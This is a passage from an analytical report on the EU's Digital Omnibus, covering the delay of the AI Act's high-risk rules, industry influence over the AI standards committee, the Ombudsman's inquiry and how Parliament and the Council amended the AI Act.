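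On 19 November the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties as part of the Digital Omnibus. The missing standards probably mattered most, since Virkkunen had made them a condition before Draghi spoke and they had still not appeared. Draghi's speech made it easier for the Commission to reverse its position in public. Support from several governments gave a proposal a good chance in the Council. Company lobbying may also have contributed, but the Commission might well have proposed a delay without the July letter.

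### The case for delay

The best argument for a delay is that companies cannot follow standards that do not yet exist, and the Act itself gives little technical detail. A company can legally comply without harmonised standards, but it loses the presumption of conformity and has to defend its own interpretation of the Act. When opening an inquiry into the AI standards, the European Ombudsman noted that following harmonised standards can in practice be the only way to show that a product complies. Small firms face the greatest risk from misinterpreting the Act because they have fewer lawyers and engineers.

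The standards were late. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023 and wanted them finished in 2025. In February 2025 a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and how the standards fitted together. The Commission acknowledged in its reply to the Ombudsman that a year later it had still not approved any of them. A senior official at the Dutch data protection authority also warned that time was running out, according to Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*.

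This argument supports a delay for high-risk systems, but not for general-purpose models, which were to rely on the code of practice. It also does not justify easier rules, since companies that lack standards need the standards and time to apply them. It gives little support for a fixed two-year delay, because the standards might have arrived much sooner or later than that.

The Act also allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver, and these give companies the same presumption of conformity. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but could issue guidance to fill the gaps. Drafting specifications would have taken time and technical expertise, so it might not have saved the August 2026 date. But the Commission chose to keep relying on the standards bodies after their work fell behind.

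### Who writes the standards

If companies had caused the delay themselves, their argument would be much weaker. Corporate Europe Observatory investigated the membership of JTC 21 in *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of members, so the group searched LinkedIn and other online sources for people who claimed to sit on the committee, or whom others described as members. It found 143:

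| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies account for 78 people, or 55%. The group acknowledges that its list is incomplete and that it could not confirm every membership. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the true share of companies and consultancies could be between 39% and 68%, depending on who the 57 unlisted experts were.

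The Commission has given two different answers on whether most of the experts working on the standards come from industry. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry still made up the majority, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That figure comes from a questionnaire sent out in March 2025, whose results are on an internal platform. The Commission did not say how many experts had answered. The "independents" may also include self-employed consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory would have counted as industry.

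More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies and nearly a quarter from US ones. The group found four current Microsoft employees, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. These seven people made up 5% of the sample, fewer than the 13 from civil society, so the figures do not show a Big Tech majority. IBM and Huawei had four each.

Multinationals can have more influence than a count of members suggests, because a company with offices in several countries can join several national standards bodies, which vote on strategic decisions and draft standards. The four organisations that the EU funds to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests have no vote. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft staff regularly head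 at least three national delegations, although they have to present the position their national committee has agreed.

Among the national committees whose membership is public, companies also make up 56% of the French one, 50% of the British one and 58% of the Dutch one, according to Kroet. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work but at most five write the standards. A company that can pay someone to write standards full time therefore has an advantage.

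### Whether companies slowed the work

The best-documented delay concerns quality management, the internal procedures a provider uses to keep its systems in line with the law. According to an anonymous expert who worked on both the European and the international committee, Big Tech pushed JTC 21 to use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management.

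Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with how an organisation is run, while the AI Act regulates products. The standard also addresses risks to the organisation, whereas the Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and keep what fitted. Corporate Europe Observatory says the dispute delayed the start of this work by more than a year. The Commission later sided with the objectors and ruled the international standard unsuitable.

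This shows that pressure from companies delayed one important standard, but not that the companies wanted the delay. Some interviewees suggested that Big Tech might be stalling deliberately to keep the work at the international level, where these companies are stronger. Corporate Europe Observatory cites no document or first-hand account of such a plan. A simpler explanation is that a company already following ISO/IEC 42001 worldwide would save money if Europe accepted it. Adopting a finished standard would also have been the quickest solution if it had met the law's requirements.

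Much of the delay to the standards has other causes. The Commission issued its first request for standards before the Act was final and replaced that request in 2025. The committee also had to turn fundamental rights into technical requirements, which no harmonised standard had done before. Standards often take years even without these difficulties.

Some of the companies asking for more time nevertheless had a say in how the standards were written. Philips, for example, signed the July letter and had two identified representatives on JTC 21. That does not mean Philips delayed the standards, and its experts may have worked hard to finish them.

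CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up work on the standards in autumn 2025. Their Technical Board adopted two decisions to support JTC 21, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In October the two bodies agreed to publish standards directly after a successful public enquiry, without the usual final vote.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

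Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025, and she opened an inquiry on 26 September (case 1974/2025/MIK). The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. It argued that the public has a right to this information because the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law.

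The Commission replied that this applies only once it has approved a standard and published the reference to it. It said that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that it had no list of the experts' affiliations. It also rejected using the conflict-of-interest rules that cover its own expert groups, saying they would exclude AI providers and their technical knowledge. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers on the committee.

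In an annex to that reply, CEN and CENELEC pointed out that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. They said they had done more than usual to inform the public, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. However, their rules keep working documents confidential.

In April 2026 Anjinho wrote to the Commission that important issues remained, especially the lack of public access to agendas, minutes and the list of members. She asked for a meeting.

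She closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration. In her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed their standards properly before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She examined the Commission's supervision, so the decision does not settle whether companies dominated the committee or slowed it down. She encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and suggested several ways to do so.

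## From lobbying requests to the Digital Omnibus and the final law

The Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025 consisted of two draft laws, the AI omnibus to amend the AI Act and the data omnibus to amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, along with the rules on cookies and several other digital laws. Parliament and the Council finished the AI omnibus in July 2026, just before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The data omnibus was still under negotiation at the end of the year.

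### How the Commission prepared the package

In spring 2025 the European Commission ran three public consultations, on AI, cybersecurity and data, each with questions about simplifying existing rules. They drew 718 responses. A call for evidence on the omnibus, open from 16 September to 14 October, drew 513. The Commission also surveyed small and medium-sized companies, and 106 answered. These figures come from its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal to amend the AI Act.

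The Commission published the package 36 days after the call for evidence closed, which left little time to read 513 submissions and redraft several laws. Officials had probably settled the main points earlier. If so, their meetings during the year may have mattered more than the written submissions. The proposal mentions "a large number of bilateral meetings" with stakeholders in 2025 but gives no number and names no participants. The published counts of Big Tech's meetings do not show how many concerned the omnibus.

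The Commission usually prepares an impact assessment for a major law, comparing several options and their likely effects, but it did not do so for the AI omnibus. It said that the amendments were "technical in nature" and that there were no policy options it could meaningfully test and compare. Instead it published a staff working document with its reasoning, stakeholders' views and estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million. It expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the proposal did not change the Act's scope or substantive requirements.

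The claim that there were no options to compare is hard to accept. The Commission could have proposed setting a fixed date for the high-risk rules instead of a conditional one, or shortening a registration form instead of abolishing the duty to register. Parliament and the Council later adopted both alternatives. Lack of time would have been a better reason for skipping the assessment, since the delay had to become law before 2 August 2026, but the Commission did not give that reason.

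### The January 2026 comparison

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with industry's lobby papers. The groups selected eight changes, five to privacy law and three to the AI Act. For each one, they described or printed the new text and quoted what companies and trade associations had asked for. All the quoted requests on the AI Act come from public submissions to the call for evidence.

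The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), a campaign group's account of the research, reports that seven of the eight changes align closely with the positions of Big Tech and its lobby groups. The exception concerns decisions that a computer makes without human involvement, such as refusing a loan. The two campaign groups think insurers were mainly responsible for that change. Insurance Europe, the insurers' association, had asked the Commission to clarify that the GDPR gives people a right in such cases and does not ban the decisions in advance. CCIA Europe had only complained that three EU laws define automated decisions in overlapping ways. The campaign groups expect Big Tech to benefit anyway, for instance by replacing human content moderators with software.

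The five privacy changes would give companies more freedom to use personal data. Data about a person would no longer count as personal for a company that cannot identify that person, even if another company could. A company could refuse a person's request for a copy of their data if the person abused this right for purposes other than data protection. It could train AI on personal data without consent by relying on its "legitimate interest", although people could opt out. If sensitive data ended up in a training set and removing it would take disproportionate effort, the company could leave it there but would have to keep it out of the system's output. Automated decisions would be lawful where a contract makes them necessary, even if a human could decide instead. The rules on cookies that involve personal data would move from the ePrivacy Directive to the GDPR, with new exceptions to consent,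 such as for measuring a website's audience.

### The three changes to the AI Act

The table follows each AI Act request to the final law. ITI is the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association with Big Tech members.

| Subject | Request | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules | DigitalEurope: at least 12 months after the standards are published | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are ready, and 2 December 2027 at the latest. For AI in products, 12 months and 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027. For AI in products, 2 August 2028 |
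| Registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk (Article 49(2)) | Dot Europe: no registration. DigitalEurope: no mandatory registration of any AI system | No registration | Registration stays, with two fewer items on the form |
| Sensitive data for detecting bias | Google and ITI: extend the permission from high-risk systems to all AI systems and general-purpose models | Extended to all, where "necessary and proportionate" | Extended to all, where "strictly necessary" and only for harmful kinds of bias |

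AI systems used in sensitive areas, such as hiring, can be exempt from the Act's high-risk rules if they perform only a narrow or preparatory task. The provider decides whether its system qualifies and, if it does, must still register it in an EU database. The Commission called this registration duty a disproportionate burden for systems that pose no significant risk.

The campaign groups said that deleting the duty would remove "any possibility of public oversight". This was true for the public, but national authorities could still have demanded the provider's written assessment if they knew that the system existed. The database is the easiest way for them to find out.

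Parliament and the Council kept the registration duty. The final text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, calls registration "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability. Providers must still name the legal condition for the exemption in the entry, but they no longer have to include a short summary of why the system is not high-risk or list the member states where it is available.

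The original Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to check whether the systems discriminate. The campaign groups say the extension lets companies use sensitive data "to train AI", which overstates it. In both the proposal and the final law, a company may use such data only to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. It must restrict access, keep the data from third parties and delete the data after correcting the bias. The groups also argue that statistical corrections for bias are often ineffective, in which case companies would collect more sensitive data for little benefit.

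Google got the extension it wanted, but with tighter limits than the Commission had proposed. For systems that are not high-risk, the final law covers only bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

### A worked example of the delay

The table shows when the rules would apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, meaning those that are not part of a regulated product. It assumes that the standards for these systems are published on the same day that the Commission confirms the standards are ready, either 1 December 2026 or 1 December 2027.

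| Version | Standards ready on 1 December 2026 | Standards ready on 1 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| DigitalEurope's formula | 1 December 2027 at the earliest | 1 December 2028 at the earliest |
| Commission's proposal | 1 June 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Final law | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |

If the standards are ready in December 2026, the final law gives companies a year and a day to prepare, which is one day more than DigitalEurope's minimum and six months more than the Commission proposed. If this takes another year, the rules apply the day after the standards are ready, and companies get a year less than DigitalEurope wanted.

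Parliament and the Council chose the latest date possible under the Commission's proposal, but removed the uncertainty about when the delay would end. The delay is 16 months for these systems and 12 months for AI in products.

### What the comparison can and cannot prove

Similar wording does not prove that a request caused a change. Late standards and requests from governments could also explain the delay. The Commission could have taken its ideas on data access and AI training from governments or regulators. The German government had asked for limits on people's right to obtain their data, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, had already issued an opinion on AI training. CCIA Europe asked the Commission to go beyond that opinion.

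Companies also lobbied those governments. In a paper dated 16 August 2025, Google asked the German government to weaken the GDPR paragraph on access requests that the Commission later proposed to change. But Google wanted companies to be able to refuse requests that take disproportionate effort to answer, while the Commission proposed a right to refuse abusive ones. The Commission's version would not help a company that receives an honest request that takes disproportionate effort to answer. By contrast, the Commission proposed almost exactly what Dot Europe had asked for on registration.

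The larger weakness is how the groups chose their cases. They started from changes the Commission had proposed and looked for matching requests, so requests it refused could not lower the score. Their own quotations include some of these refused requests. Meta wanted to pause the implementation and enforcement of the AI Act, but the duties for general-purpose models stayed in force. DigitalEurope wanted to abolish mandatory registration, but the Commission kept it for high-risk systems. A better test would list every request in a company's submission and count how many the Commission granted, then do the same for consumer and civil rights groups.

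DigitalEurope said it wanted a delay because companies needed "sufficient time for adaptation". Its director-general had also complained earlier about complex rules. If companies really were struggling, they and the Commission may have proposed similar changes because they saw the same problem.

The European Commission defends the AI omnibus in much the same way, saying that feedback from many kinds of stakeholders "converged" on the need to make some digital rules simpler to apply, and that small and medium-sized firms should benefit most. It also says the changes do not lower the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. But it acknowledges that opinions differed on some of the more specific measures.

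### How Parliament and the Council changed the AI omnibus

Parliament voted on its amendments on 26 March 2026 and had reached a deal with the Council by mid-May. It approved the agreed text on 16 June, as recorded in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council approved it on 29 June. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, six days before most high-risk rules were originally due to apply.

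Several of the additions help manufacturers. The AI Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component, so AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance does not make the product high-risk. The Commission can exempt other products from individual AI Act requirements where existing safety law protects people equally well.

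Other changes are stricter than the Commission's proposal. The law adds two bans that the Commission had not proposed, one on "nudifier" systems, which create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026. They also cover general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

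The Commission had also wanted to end companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. The final law weakens this duty instead. Companies must support their employees' learning but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Providers whose image, audio, video or text generators were already on the market got until 2 December 2026 to make the output detectable as artificial, two months earlier than the deadline the Commission had proposed.

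The law also removes the Commission's power to give the code of practice for general-purpose models general validity throughout the EU, which had been one of its bargaining tools with companies that refused to sign. The Commission itself proposed this change, arguing that such powers should exist only where strictly necessary. The AI Office, however, gained powers to investigate and fine providers of many AI systems built on their own general-purpose models, and providers of AI systems embedded in very large online platforms and search engines.

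### Lobbying over the data omnibus

By January 2026 Meta had recorded 38 meetings with far-right members of the European Parliament since the 2024 election, compared with one in the previous term, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. In the week of 8 December 2025 it met four of these members, and most of the records of those meetings mention the Digital Omnibus. In The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules*, Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory attributed such meetings largely to the far right's support for the Commission's plans.

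The actual increase is probably smaller than the recorded one. Until late 2023 most members did not have to publish their meetings with lobbyists, so the earlier count may be too low. The 38 also include meetings with the European Conservatives and Reformists, which not everyone would call far-right. Still, it makes sense for a company to seek votes from the right, since the Social Democrats had called the omnibus unacceptable deregulation.

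In the Council, the data omnibus at first moved away from what the companies wanted. Early in 2026, several governments, led by Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, tried to reverse some of the Commission's proposals. That March, Martin Ruby, Meta's chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries, emailed a Danish official, saying he had heard about this and asking to talk. Duffy (2026) published the email in October in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, as part of new research by the two campaign groups.

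Duffy describes Ruby as highly alarmed, but the quoted passage is a short, polite question. It shows that Meta was closely following the Council's confidential work and had a contact it could ask, but not what the official answered or whether Denmark changed its position.

Ireland took over the Council presidency in July. In September the privacy group noyb said in *AI* (2026) that a leaked Irish proposal on AI and personal data put AI companies' profits before people's fundamental rights. The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026) reported that Google hosted a reception in Brussels to mark the Irish presidency while protesters stood across the street.

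The governments agreed their position on 21 October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to Duffy, the Irish text restored many of the Commission's proposals with German support, further weakened some of the remaining safeguards and included many of Big Tech's main demands. But the governments rejected one of the most important changes in the January comparison. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and added standards for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace people's names. They also want to update the rules on third-party cookies and make it easier to train AI on personal data.

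The technology industry was also dissatisfied with the Digital Omnibus. In December 2025, a month after the proposal, CCIA Europe warned governments not to let the simplification stall, and the campaign groups noted that tech lobbyists were already asking for further cuts to the AI Act. DigitalEurope and Microsoft had wanted the data omnibus to narrow the definition of personal data, but the Council has now refused to do so.

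The Council still has to reach an agreement with Parliament. In *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*, Transparency International EU objects to the MEP leading Parliament's work on the file because she used to work for Meta. The organisation says she failed to declare this as a potential conflict of interest, although Parliament's code of conduct requires it.
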